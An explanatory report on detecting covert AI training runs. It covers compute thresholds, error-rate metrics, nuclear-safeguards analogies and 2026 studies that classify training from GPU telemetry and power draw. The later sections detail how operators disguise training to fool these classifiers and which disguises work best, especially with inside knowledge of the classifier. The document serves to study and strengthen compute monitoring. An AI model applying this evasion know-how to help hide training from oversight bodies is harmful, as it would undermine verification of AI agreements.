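# False alarms and misses in detecting covert AI training clusters

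## What covert training is and the two ways a detector can be wrong

Covert training means secretly training an artificial intelligence (AI) model in breach of a duty to declare the training or a limit on it. Since 2023, governments have introduced duties to declare training, and researchers have proposed much stricter limits for a future treaty. Most of these rules are based on the amount of computation used, because it is fairly easy to define and add up, whereas nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

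The rules work only if somebody can tell when a training run breaks them. A detector is anything that uses observations to decide whether to raise an alarm, such as software, a team of satellite analysts, or an inspector walking through a building. It is wrong if it raises an alarm over something innocent (a false alarm) or fails to raise one during a real violation (a miss).

### Training, inference and the need for many chips

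A modern AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers called parameters. Training is the computation that sets them. A program runs data through the model, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts the parameters slightly, and repeats this many times. Inference means using the finished model, for instance to answer a question, without changing its parameters. It can run on the same chips as training.

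*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary, defines training broadly as any process that optimizes a model's parameters. This includes pre-training, the expensive first stage, and fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data.

Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip often used as a yardstick, can do 989 trillion of these per second at 16-bit precision, but real workloads reach only part of that speed. At 34% of it, one H100 would need about 9,400 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. Finishing in 90 days would take tens of thousands of chips. The H100's rated speed implies about 38,000 at this utilization, while *Governing Through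 the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives around 60,000 for the same job at the same utilization.

Those chips also need fast connections. A large run spreads one model across all of them, and they must keep combining their corrections to the parameters (the gradients). Inference is easier to divide because separate groups of chips can serve different users. Scher and colleagues note that with the algorithms of 2025, training needs much higher bandwidth than inference. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest a control based on this difference, in which 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but their outside connection would be fast enough only for text and too slow for gradients. They also warn that better methods of distributed training could let several sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips, carry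 out one large run together, so large runs may not always need a single giant building.

For now, the largest AI data centers are giant facilities. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which draws on satellite images, permits and company disclosures, ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Nearly all the electricity the hardware uses becomes heat, so a site needs cooling equipment on a matching scale, and peak demand for the whole facility is roughly 1.2 to 1.4 times the power of the computing hardware.

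### The rules, and how small a violation can be

US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, is the main past example. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences (Federal Register, 2023). Owners also had to report any cluster in a single data center that had networking above 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. The order also called for regulations requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

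The order let developers train any model as long as they reported the run, so covert training under it would have meant an unreported run, even if the model was harmless. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

The proposal by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes much further. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, a country would have to report each run in advance, hand over the training code, give supervised access to the data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10^22 would have no oversight. A separate limit of 10^23 would apply to further training of models that predate the agreement, because by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had openly released many of them. To make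 these limits verifiable, any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. Scher and colleagues say the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

They chose the 16-chip limit by calculating how long a violation would take on a cluster that size. Sixteen H100s at 8-bit precision and 50% utilization, which they call realistic but optimistic, reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. An undeclared cluster just under the limit could therefore cross the monitoring threshold in about a week, but would need about two years for a prohibited run.

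About 390 H100s would finish a 10^24 run in a month, so enforcing this treaty means looking for hundreds of chips, rather than the tens of thousands relevant to the American order. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, covers only rules on thousands of chips running for several months, partly because checks that rely on sampling and approximate measurement may fail to tell a small violation from statistical noise.

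There is pressure to lower the thresholds. The EU AI Act already imposes extra duties at 10^25 FLOP (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier (IT之家, December 2026, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*). It now recommends 10^25 as the regulatory line. Training such models would not break a 10^26 rule, so leaving them unflagged would reflect a gap in the rule and would not count as a miss.

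### Who would do the detecting

A cloud provider is often the closest observer. According to Heim and colleagues, providers already record which chips a customer rents and for how long so they can bill for them, and they collect power and network data to maintain their machines. By design, they typically can't inspect the customer's code or data. A national regulator mostly sees what companies report to it, though it can demand records and send investigators.

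Under the draft treaty, an international technical body would coordinate inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measuring devices at declared sites. The United States and China would also run their own intelligence efforts, since neither is likely to trust the other or the technical body. An intelligence service can use satellites, intercepted communications and human sources without the suspect's permission, but Baker and colleagues observe that outsiders have trouble checking what it reports.

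### Two detection problems

These observers have two separate tasks. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes unauthorized training runs from unauthorized data centers. Baker and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction, between accounting for all use of known data centers and making sure that nobody has others.

A known cluster is a group of AI chips whose location and owner are known. Working out whether its chips are training a model, running one or doing something else is called workload classification. The evidence comes from power draw, heat, network traffic between machines and how busy the processors are. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips under a fairly constant load, communicating in regular patterns, with little traffic to the internet.

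Innocent work such as scientific simulation, graphics and inference for millions of users runs on the same hardware as covert training. Lawful training is the hardest to distinguish from it, because an approved run and a forbidden one may produce identical power and network readings. Even a classifier that separates training from inference perfectly therefore can't detect covert training on its own. Someone has to compare its output with what the operator declared, or add up the computation and check whether it exceeds the limit.

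Heim and colleagues call this adding up "compute accounting". Its simplest form needs only billing data, because multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the hours billed gives the most compute a customer could have used in a training run. A customer can lower the total each provider calculates by training part of a model with one provider and continuing with another, much as money launderers split a large deposit into small ones.

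A hidden facility is a site with AI chips that the monitoring body does not know about, so the body has to find the site before it can take readings there. Wasil and colleagues list the possible signals: buildings and cooling units on satellite images, heat visible in infrared, unexplained load on the electricity grid, chip shipments in customs records, large purchases, and reports from insiders. Ordinary data centers and other plants that use a lot of power can be mistaken for hidden facilities. Someone hiding a site could put it underground, pump its heat into a large body of water, or build it inside a power station.

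Smaller data centers are harder to find. Scher and colleagues judge that finding one with 100,000 chips is easy and that finding one with 10,000 is probably still fairly easy. They call the difficulty unclear at 1,000 chips and say that detection may become quite difficult below 100. These are judgments, not measurements, but they place the 390-chip violation worked out above between "unclear" and "quite difficult". Even Epoch AI, which catalogs sites that mostly aren't hidden, has more trouble locating those below 100 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centers later.

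Monitoring known clusters and searching for hidden ones must both work. Baker and colleagues point out that a violator who wants to avoid being caught will pick the route with the lowest chance of detection, so the whole system is only about as good as its weaker half. If monitoring catches 95% of violations at known clusters and the search catches 30% of hidden sites, a careful violator builds a hidden site and faces a 30% chance of being caught. Baker and colleagues add that even this can overstate the chance of detection, because a violator might combine a little unaccounted-for computing at a declared site with a little more at an undeclared one.

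### Four outcomes and the rates they give

In either task, each case a detector examines ends in one of four ways. A case might be one customer's workload over a month, or one suspicious building. In an invented example, a monitoring body examines 10,000 cases, of which 100 are covert training and 9,900 are innocent.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert training | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives, or misses) | 100 |
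| Innocent | 495 (false positives, or false alarms) | 9,405 (true negatives) | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The detection rate is the share of real cases that raise an alarm, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. In other fields it is called recall, sensitivity or the true positive rate. The false negative rate is the share of real cases that raise no alarm, here 10%. Both rates use only the top row, so the number of innocent cases doesn't affect them.

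The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that raise an alarm, here 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. The specificity is one minus that rate, or 95%.

Precision is the share of alarms that are real. In the first column of the table, it is 90 out of 585, or about 15%. People easily confuse it with the false positive rate, which is the chance that an innocent operator is wrongly flagged. The false positive rate here is 5%, but about 85% of alarms are false because innocent cases outnumber violations 99 to 1 (Bayes' rule gives the general formula). Innocent operators care about the false positive rate, while an official deciding whether to accuse somebody based on one alarm needs to know the precision.

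Accuracy is the share of all cases that the detector gets right. Here it is 90 plus 9,405 out of 10,000, or just under 95%. A detector that never raises an alarm would have an accuracy of 99%, because it would get all 9,900 innocent cases right and only the 100 violations wrong. It would score higher than the detector that caught 90 violations, even though its detection rate would be zero and it would give a monitoring body no information.

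The detection rate alone is just as easy to inflate. A detector that raises an alarm in every case catches all 100 violations, a detection rate of 100%, but it also accuses all 9,900 innocent parties. A claim that a method detects covert training "with 95% accuracy" or "catches 90% of violations" is therefore not enough to show whether the method is useful. Judging that requires both the detection rate and the false positive rate. Calculating the precision also requires the base rate, which is the share of examined cases that are real violations. The base rate in the table is set at 1%, but nobody knows the actual rate for covert training.

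## Deciding what counts as a detection

The table at the end of the last section counted 10,000 cases, but a case could be anything from one chip to a whole country. Changing the definition of a case changes the error rates, even if the detector stays the same. So before measuring error rates, an evaluator has to decide what counts as one case (the unit), how large a violation the detector must catch, how quickly it must do so, and how someone will later find out whether a violation occurred.

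### One job, several error rates

The smallest practical unit is one chip over a few seconds or minutes. Larger units are the job (one program running on one or many chips), the cluster, the site and the country. Software that reads power or network sensors naturally scores short windows of time, but a cloud provider wants to know about a customer's job, and a treaty body about a country.

Suppose a detector flags 90% of the windows in a training job and 5% of the windows in an innocent one, and that it looks at 20 windows per job. Somebody still has to choose how many flagged windows make an alarm. If errors in different windows are independent, that choice leads to very different results:

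| Flagged windows needed for an alarm, out of 20 | Detection rate per job | False positive rate per job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.99% | 64% |
| 3 | over 99.99% | 7.5% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | about 1 in 90 million |
| 20 | 12% | effectively zero |

Longer jobs make the one-window rule even worse. A job on 390 chips for a month, the size of the treaty violation worked out earlier, contains about 17 million one-minute windows. A detector that wrongly flagged only one window in 10,000 would still flag an innocent job of that size about 1,700 times.

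The figure of 1 in 90 million is too optimistic because it assumes that errors within a job are independent, which they rarely are. A detector that mistakes a weather simulation for training at noon will probably make the same mistake at one o'clock. In the extreme case, the detector classifies every window in a job the same way, and the rates per job are 90% and 5% under all four rules. Real jobs fall between independence and this extreme, and finding out where requires testing the detector on whole jobs.

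The same arithmetic applies to larger units. If a country has 200 innocent sites and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm in a given month, the chance of at least one false alarm that month is 87%, so the country would face a false accusation in most months.

The rules mostly apply to another unit, the model. They count all the operations used to train it, which a developer can spread over several jobs, clusters or cloud companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that billing records leave out machines that developers own. A detector that is rarely wrong about individual jobs could still miss a violation split into ten jobs that each stay below the limit.

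### How large a violation, and how soon

Large violations are easier to catch than small ones, so a detection rate needs a size attached to it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has a formula that makes the dependence explicit. The IAEA (2022) gives it in its *Safeguards Glossary* as a way to decide how many containers to check:

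n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of containers, D is the smallest number a violator would have to tamper with to get the amount in question, and β is the acceptable chance of missing every tampered container. Inspectors round n up to a whole number.

The formula works for chips too. If 390 of a cluster's 10,000 chips are doing forbidden work, inspectors must check 59 random chips for a 90% chance of picking at least one of the 390. If the violation uses only 16 chips, they must check 1,341. Both numbers hold only if inspectors always recognize forbidden work on a chip they check.

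Chips are also harder to inspect than containers of plutonium, because an operator can stop a forbidden job when inspectors arrive, whereas missing plutonium stays missing. For short-lived events, the IAEA considers how long the evidence lasts. If inspectors visit on one random day in every 90, a 30-day training run has about a one-in-three chance of coinciding with a visit.

The time allowed for detection should depend on the number of chips. At the speed assumed in the last section, 390 H100s need a month to perform 10^24 operations. If the work divides perfectly, 3,900 need three days and 39,000 need about seven hours. A monthly check might catch a violation on a small cluster before the training finishes, but would be far too slow for a very large one.

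Evaluators also have to set a deadline for the alarm, because a detection rate of 95% could count alarms raised during a training run or after it. An alarm halfway through a run gives the authorities a chance to stop it. A week after the run ends, the developer may have copied the parameters elsewhere, and an alarm can lead only to an investigation or a penalty.

False positive rates also need a stated time period. A 1% chance of a false alarm each month means about an 11% chance of at least one over a year, if the months are independent.

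### How anyone finds out the truth

To calculate the rate of false alarms or misses, an evaluator needs ground truth, meaning a reliable record of which cases were real violations. Researchers in an experiment have this record because they start the jobs themselves, but a monitoring body in the field usually doesn't. It may learn which alarms were false by investigating them, but it has little reason to investigate a case that raised no alarm. Its records will therefore count an undiscovered violation as a correct decision.

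Investigations can also end without an answer. Suppose a body looks into 20 alarms, confirms 4 as violations, clears 10, and can't resolve the remaining 6 because the operators refuse access. Its precision is between 20% and 50%, depending on how many of the unresolved cases were violations.

Developers' own reports are a weak substitute for ground truth. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on compute figures reported by developers, and that none has set up an independent technical way to check them. A developer that hides a training run will also leave it out of its reports. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) describes a plan to embed outside evaluators in the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, to monitor figures such as how it divides its computing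 power. This would give much better evidence about Anthropic, but a company that is hiding something is unlikely to agree to such monitoring.

Nuclear history shows that misses can stay hidden for a long time. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures. But an earlier IAEA system concentrated on sites that countries had declared and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. The strongest systems could also have undiscovered failures, since the earlier system's record would have looked clean until those sites came to light.

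A monitoring body could stage violations and count how many its detector catches. This would measure the detection rate, but only for the hiding methods the testers thought of.

### How nuclear safeguards state the goal

The IAEA's safeguards are the best-developed example of fixing these choices in advance. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) describes their core purpose as "timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". Inspectors need numbers for these terms before they can plan around them. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group submitted estimates for four detection goals in 1977. The group described them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluation, not as requirements, and the agency accepted them on that basis.

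The 2022 glossary contains these figures:

| Term | Meaning | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Significant quantity | Roughly the amount of material that might be enough for a nuclear explosive | 8 kg of plutonium; 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium; 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium |
| Conversion time | Time needed to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from pure compounds; 1–3 months from plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel; 3–12 months from less enriched uranium |
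| Detection probability | Chance of identifying a diversion | 20%, 50% or 90%, for low, medium and high levels of checking |
| False alarm probability | Chance that the analysis indicates missing material when nobody has diverted any | generally small, for example 1% |

The IAEA uses the conversion time to work out how quickly it must detect a diversion. Its timeliness goal concerns abrupt diversion, in which a country removes a significant quantity all at once. A separate quantity goal also covers material that a country removes gradually over an accounting period.

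For a store of plutonium oxide, a pure compound, the full goal might be to detect the removal of 8 kg within one to three weeks, with a 90% probability of detection and a 1% chance of a false alarm. Inspectors plan for 90% but achieve less if their instruments sometimes miss a container that someone has tampered with.

Measurement error limits which combinations of these numbers are possible. Inspectors compare the amount of material in the records with the amount they measure. If the error in that difference follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, an alarm threshold of 2.33σ gives a false alarm probability of 1%. Inspectors then have at least a 90% chance of catching a loss of 3.61σ or more. To catch a loss of 8 kg with that probability, σ must be no more than about 2.2 kg. If σ were 4 kg, the chance would be only 37%.

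Compute accounting has the same problem. A site with 100,000 H100s, running at the speed assumed earlier, performs about 2.6 × 10^26 operations a month. To catch a hidden run of 10^24 operations with 90% probability and a 1% false alarm rate, the accounting error would need a standard deviation of about 0.1% of that total. If the standard deviation were 1%, the detection probability would be only about 3%. The IAEA warns that diversion can be hard to detect at nuclear plants with very large inventories for the same reason.

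### The same sentence for AI training

An equivalent goal for known clusters might be: "If anyone uses a known cluster to train a model with more than 10^24 operations without approval, the monitoring body will raise an alarm with 90% probability before the run reaches that total. It will raise a false alarm for no more than 1% of innocent clusters in any year."

Only the 10^24 limit comes from an actual proposal, the draft treaty discussed earlier. The 90% and 1% figures come from nuclear safeguards, and nobody has shown that a detector can meet them. Ansari found no published study that measured false positive rates for detecting training from power use, and wrote that researchers must establish those rates before regulators can rely on the method.

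The size and the deadline also lack a firm basis. A significant quantity is based on the material needed to build a bomb, and 8 kg of plutonium will be as dangerous in ten years as it is today. No comparable fixed amount of computation makes a model dangerous. Setting the deadline would require something like the IAEA's table of conversion times, with separate entries for different numbers and types of chips. The seven-hour and one-month runs above could be a starting point, but the table would also have to cover shorter kinds of training.

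The sentence does not cover ground truth either. A monitoring body would have to decide in advance what evidence could confirm or refute an alarm, and who could demand that evidence.

Hidden facilities need a separate goal, set for each country, because the monitoring body has no list of sites to sample from. The IAEA can conclude that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use if it evaluates all the available information and finds no indications of undeclared material or activities. That judgment about a whole country would be hard to turn into a detection rate.

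### Why the target moves

Even if governments agreed on such a sentence, changes in how developers train models would keep altering what it covers.

One change is the growth of reinforcement learning. In this stage, which follows pre-training, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference. As a rule of thumb, generating a token (a word or part of one) takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. Inference would make up about a quarter of the operations if the developer trained the model on each attempt once.

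Inference can take up much more of the time, because chips are usually less efficient when they generate text one token at a time. If they reached 5% of their rated speed while generating and 40% while learning, they would spend 73% of their time on inference. In the 20-window example, a detector that classified every window correctly would then flag only five or six, so it would miss the job under the rule that requires ten.

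Reinforcement learning can make a big difference to what a model can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), notes that it does not affect pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Kaplan's comparison of three OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either and scored 137. A limit based on pretraining alone would have restricted GPT-4.5 before the more capable o1.

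Fine-tuning poses a different problem because a run can be very small. A fine-tuning run of 10^22 operations would take 390 H100s about seven hours. It could add a dangerous ability to a model whose main training was lawful or predated the rules. Ansari lists fine-tuning among the ways around a compute threshold, along with distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another.

Better software also lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute, according to Epoch AI. Kaplan says that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took under 10^26 operations, as mentioned in the last section, and that many took considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification on Twitter that this total includes reinforcement learning. So Anthropic didn't stay below 10^26 simply by leaving the later stages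 of training out of the count.

BackslashN considers this really bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute, because unmonitored chips may soon be enough for dangerous models, if they aren't already. Vladimir Nesov replies that "most" means Anthropic's largest models could have used more, and that the important question is how much computation the more dangerous abilities require. Both points are reasonable. Kaplan's figure shows that a 10^26 rule would miss some very capable models, but it doesn't show how small a dangerous one can be.

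Nesov guesses that new training methods in 2026 cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about three. If that happened every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over four years. The number of H100s needed to train it in a month would fall from about 39,000 to 390, and a hidden site with so few would be much harder to find.

Baker suggests updating the threshold as algorithms improve, so that it still covers high-risk development. But the largest training runs have also been growing, so a fixed threshold covers more models over time. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, while Anthropic wants regulators to use 10^25. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of models to check, but would exclude capable models that took little computation to train. Any change would also affect which cases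 count as violations, so a detection rate measured under the old threshold might not hold under the new one.

### Training and inference as a legal boundary

Many of these difficulties arise because the law distinguishes training from inference, and that distinction is open to question.

There are good reasons to keep the distinction between training and inference. It is simple to state, since training changes a model's parameters and inference does not. A rule based on it leaves ordinary use of AI alone, whereas a limit on all computation could require approval for services with millions of users. The distinction also has some basis in how developers build models. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki accepts that new methods can blur the phases of training, but argues that developers can still separate pre-training, which creates a model's hard-to-predict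 abilities, from later work to bring them out. Pre-training is also the phase that looks least like inference.

A legal definition also doesn't have to match what a sensor can detect. Lawmakers could amend the draft treaty's broad definition of training so that answers count toward the total if the developer uses them to adjust a model. Reinforcement learning would then count as training, even though much of the work is inference.

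It is hard to prove that a computation serves training, because a chip performs the same computation whether its answer goes to a customer or into a training file. The developer may not decide which until months later, so there may be no correct label for a detector to find when the computation takes place. A stricter limit on one kind of training also moves effort elsewhere. According to IT之家, Kaplan warned that restricting pre-training alone could push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning.

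Some alternatives avoid the boundary. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, argues that regulation should also consider what models can do and how quickly AI is speeding up research, IT之家 reports. Kaplan favors a mix of measures that includes capability tests and outside auditors based at the company. These would catch a dangerous model however its developer made it, but they require access to the model or the company, so they can't help find a run that its operator is hiding.

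The boundary between training and inference therefore seems worth keeping as a legal definition, provided the law counts inference done during reinforcement learning as training. The boundary matters little for hidden facilities, because under the draft treaty an undeclared cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s is a violation whatever it runs. At known clusters, power and network readings may show that chips are generating text, but inspectors would need the operator's records and a way to check them to find out whether that text was later used to train a model.

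## Measuring errors on known chips

Several studies from 2026 begin to fill the gap Ansari described. On chips where someone can take readings, they measure how often a detector mistakes other work for training and how often it misses training.

Earlier researchers had mostly studied computers whose users weren't trying to hide their work. In 2022, the MIT Supercloud project released data on more than 3,000 AI-chip jobs, and classifiers trained on it could tell ten AI model designs apart with 95% accuracy. Other teams recognized programs on scientific supercomputers from power draw alone. A 2026 system called WAVE identified types of inference with 87–93% accuracy, but its detailed measurements made jobs take 13 to 54 times as long.

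In two of the newer studies, the researchers also tried to fool their own classifiers. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia chips already report about themselves. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used external measurements of the electric current flowing into a chip. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also produced the draft treaty.

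### Why training leaves a physical trace

Training repeats a short cycle called a step. It starts with a forward pass, in which the chip runs data through the model, much as it does in inference. In the backward pass that follows, the chip works back from the error, layer by layer, to find how each parameter should change. Each layer needs two calculations, one for its own parameters and one to carry the error to the layer before it. Each calculation takes about as much arithmetic as the layer's forward pass, so the backward pass takes about twice as much as the forward pass. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter for each token, compared with two for inference.

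Arithmetic on a chip uses energy because it switches transistors. Rahman and Tajdari argue that an operator can move this energy use around or do less training, but can't eliminate it while still updating the model.

A chip doesn't always draw more power when it is training, because a chip doing inference can be just as busy, processing more text. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 non-training setups on an H100. In 101 of them, the arithmetic intensity (the amount of arithmetic per byte of memory traffic) fell within the range for training. A detector therefore needs to track how the readings change over time.

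The optimizer update, the last part of a training step, is especially helpful for telling training from inference. The chip reads every parameter it is training and its calculated correction, does a little arithmetic, and writes the new value back. Memory speed limits this work, so the arithmetic circuits are idle much of the time and the current briefly dips. Inference has no such phase. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the update made training stand out most. Nearly all of the signal lay below 20,000 cycles per second, and the phases of a step differed most clearly below 200.

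### Nine readings, once a second

Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine readings every second: how busy the processor and memory were, how much memory was in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data traffic in each direction. None of these exposes a customer's code, data or model. The recordings covered 1,404 runs and about 117 chip-hours on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop processor to the B200, a large data-center chip. Of these runs, 446 were ordinary training, 421 were disguised training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other activities, such as scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and idling.

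They divided each run into 30-second windows, starting a new one every 15 seconds, and summarized each window in 166 numbers, such as average power and how regularly the power rose and fell. A random forest, a set of decision trees that vote on the answer, then labeled each window as training or something else.

The classifier's accuracy was 98.2%, its detection rate 98.9% and its false positive rate 3.06%. Nearly all of the runs, including the disguised ones, contributed windows to this test, so the detection rate covers disguised as well as ordinary training. But the classifier was built partly from other runs with the same disguises.

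A false positive rate of 3.06% is high for continuous monitoring. One chip doing innocent work all day produces 2,880 separate 30-second windows, about 88 of which would be false alarms. These would probably be concentrated in a few kinds of work that the classifier handles badly, so customers who do that work would be falsely flagged more often than others.

### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the cables feeding a single Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. The probe took only one kind of reading, about 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, ten for each workload. The workloads were inference and three kinds of training on each of 17 openly available AI models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, plus 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. They then made 680 recordings of four kinds of disguised training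 on the same 17 models.

The detector uses two random forests. One decides whether the chip is doing AI work, and if it is, the other decides whether that work is training or inference. The detector sorted the ordinary recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Always answering "training" would have scored 55%. Accuracy stayed above 92% even at 1/256 of the original sampling rate, so the extremely fast sampling was mostly unnecessary.

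An accuracy of 97% means about 30 mistakes in 930 recordings, but they aren't equally serious. For someone looking for training, mistaking a scientific program for training is a false alarm, while mistaking it for inference matters little. The 3% error rate includes both kinds of mistake, so it isn't comparable to the 3.06% false positive rate that Rahman and Tajdari measured.

The inference recordings also cover only the reading of prompts, not the generation of text, which is much of what chips do in a real chat service. Reading a prompt is very similar to the forward pass of training, so the test is demanding in that respect.

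### What each test leaves out

A classifier can score well by memorizing its examples, so researchers test it on cases they left out while building it. The choice of cases determines how well the score predicts performance in real use.

| Left out of the data used to build the classifier | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Individual runs | Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy |
| One ordinary workload | Rahman and Tajdari | 97.6% accuracy on average |
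| One type of chip | Rahman and Tajdari | 100% accuracy on eight types, above 99% on the ninth |
| Some of the AI models | Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy |
| One family of disguises, without inside knowledge of the classifier | Rahman and Tajdari | 95.2% detection on average |
| One family of disguises, with inside knowledge | Rahman and Tajdari | 43% and 87% detection for the two families |
| One of four disguises | Gargiulo and Kulp | at least 99% detection for three, 48–88% for the fourth |

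Splitting by run puts all windows from a run in either the data used to build the classifier or the data used to test it. Neighboring windows overlap by half, so otherwise the test would reuse some of the same readings. But another run of the same program can still be on the other side of the split, so the 98.2% applies to programs that the monitor already has examples of.

Leaving a type of chip out of a classifier's training data shows whether the classifier will work on new hardware. The near-perfect results appear to come only from undisguised work, which would explain why they are better than 98.2%. Many of the same programs had also run on the other eight types of chip, so the results are weaker evidence about new software. The results also depended on data from a variety of chips. Classifiers built on a single consumer chip were often right less than half the time on data-center chips.

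Gargiulo and Kulp tested on AI models left out of the training data because a monitor usually won't have recordings of a customer's own model. Their 97% result therefore comes from conditions closer to practice than splitting the recordings by run would provide, although all the recordings came from one chip.

Neither study left out a whole customer or data center, because the researchers ran all the jobs themselves. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their data contain no inference service handling many users at once and no large-scale data processing. Both are common in real data centers, and the false positive rate for them is unknown. Neither study lists reinforcement learning among its ordinary training runs, though reinforcement learning mixes training and inference, which could make it particularly hard to classify.

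### When the operator hides the training

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari designed new disguises to beat the current classifier, then rebuilt the classifier with examples of those disguises. This produced 20 families of disguises. For the last round, they assumed that the operator could examine the classifier's inner workings.

If a test contains only disguised training, accuracy on it equals the detection rate. The table compares the classifier that existed before each round with one rebuilt afterwards using examples of other disguises from that round, but none from the family being tested.

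| Class of disguise | Detection by the earlier classifier | Detection by the rebuilt classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Changing how busy the chip looks | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| Using less memory or imitating other work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| Making training resemble inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| Mostly combinations of earlier disguises, on one chip | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| Disguises across several chips | 71–100% | at least 99.6% |
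| Disguises based on inside knowledge | 6–100% | 43–87% |

Once the data included examples of a particular disguise, the classifier caught it every time. A real violator would have no reason to provide such examples, so expecting the same detection rate would be too optimistic.

The rebuilt classifiers caught 95.2% on average across the 18 families that didn't use inside knowledge, and 92.2% across all 20. (Gargiulo and Kulp give the 20-family average as 98.2%, but that figure is the overall accuracy.) These averages weight every family equally, whereas a violator would choose the one most likely to work. The false negative rate was 41% for the worst family without inside knowledge and 57% for the worst family with it.

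Even those tests may overstate accuracy, because the rebuilt classifiers had examples of closely related disguises. The earlier classifiers are a better guide to performance against a new type of disguise. The classifier available at the time missed about half of the first disguises that made training resemble inference.

Rahman and Tajdari describe the round with inside knowledge as a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its classifier. That may understate the risk, since they have released their own classifier publicly. A regulator could keep its version secret, but if it used similar public data and methods, a well-funded operator could probably build a classifier similar enough to practice against.

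Gargiulo and Kulp found a similar pattern with the current probe. They built classifiers with examples of three disguises and tested each on the fourth. The classifiers caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the four disguises. For the hardest, which makes training resemble inference, the detection rate was somewhere between 48% and 88%, a range that reflects the variation among the 17 AI models. When a classifier had examples of all four disguises but not of the AI model in the test, detection of the hardest one rose to 86–100%, so a new disguise lowered detection more than a new AI model did.

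Adding a separate rule that looks for the brief dip during an optimizer update raised detection of the hardest disguise to at least 98%. However, the rule was designed with this disguise in mind, so the result doesn't show how well it would detect a new one.

All four disguises slowed training, by between 28% and 69% in measurements on four AI models. To still finish in a month, the 390-chip violation from earlier would need between about 540 and 1,270 chips. An operator with fewer chips would have to train longer, which gives the monitor more time to notice. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that disguises like these are uneconomic at the scale of the largest models. That may be true for a company competing with others, but a government that badly wanted a secret model might accept training at a third of the normal speed.

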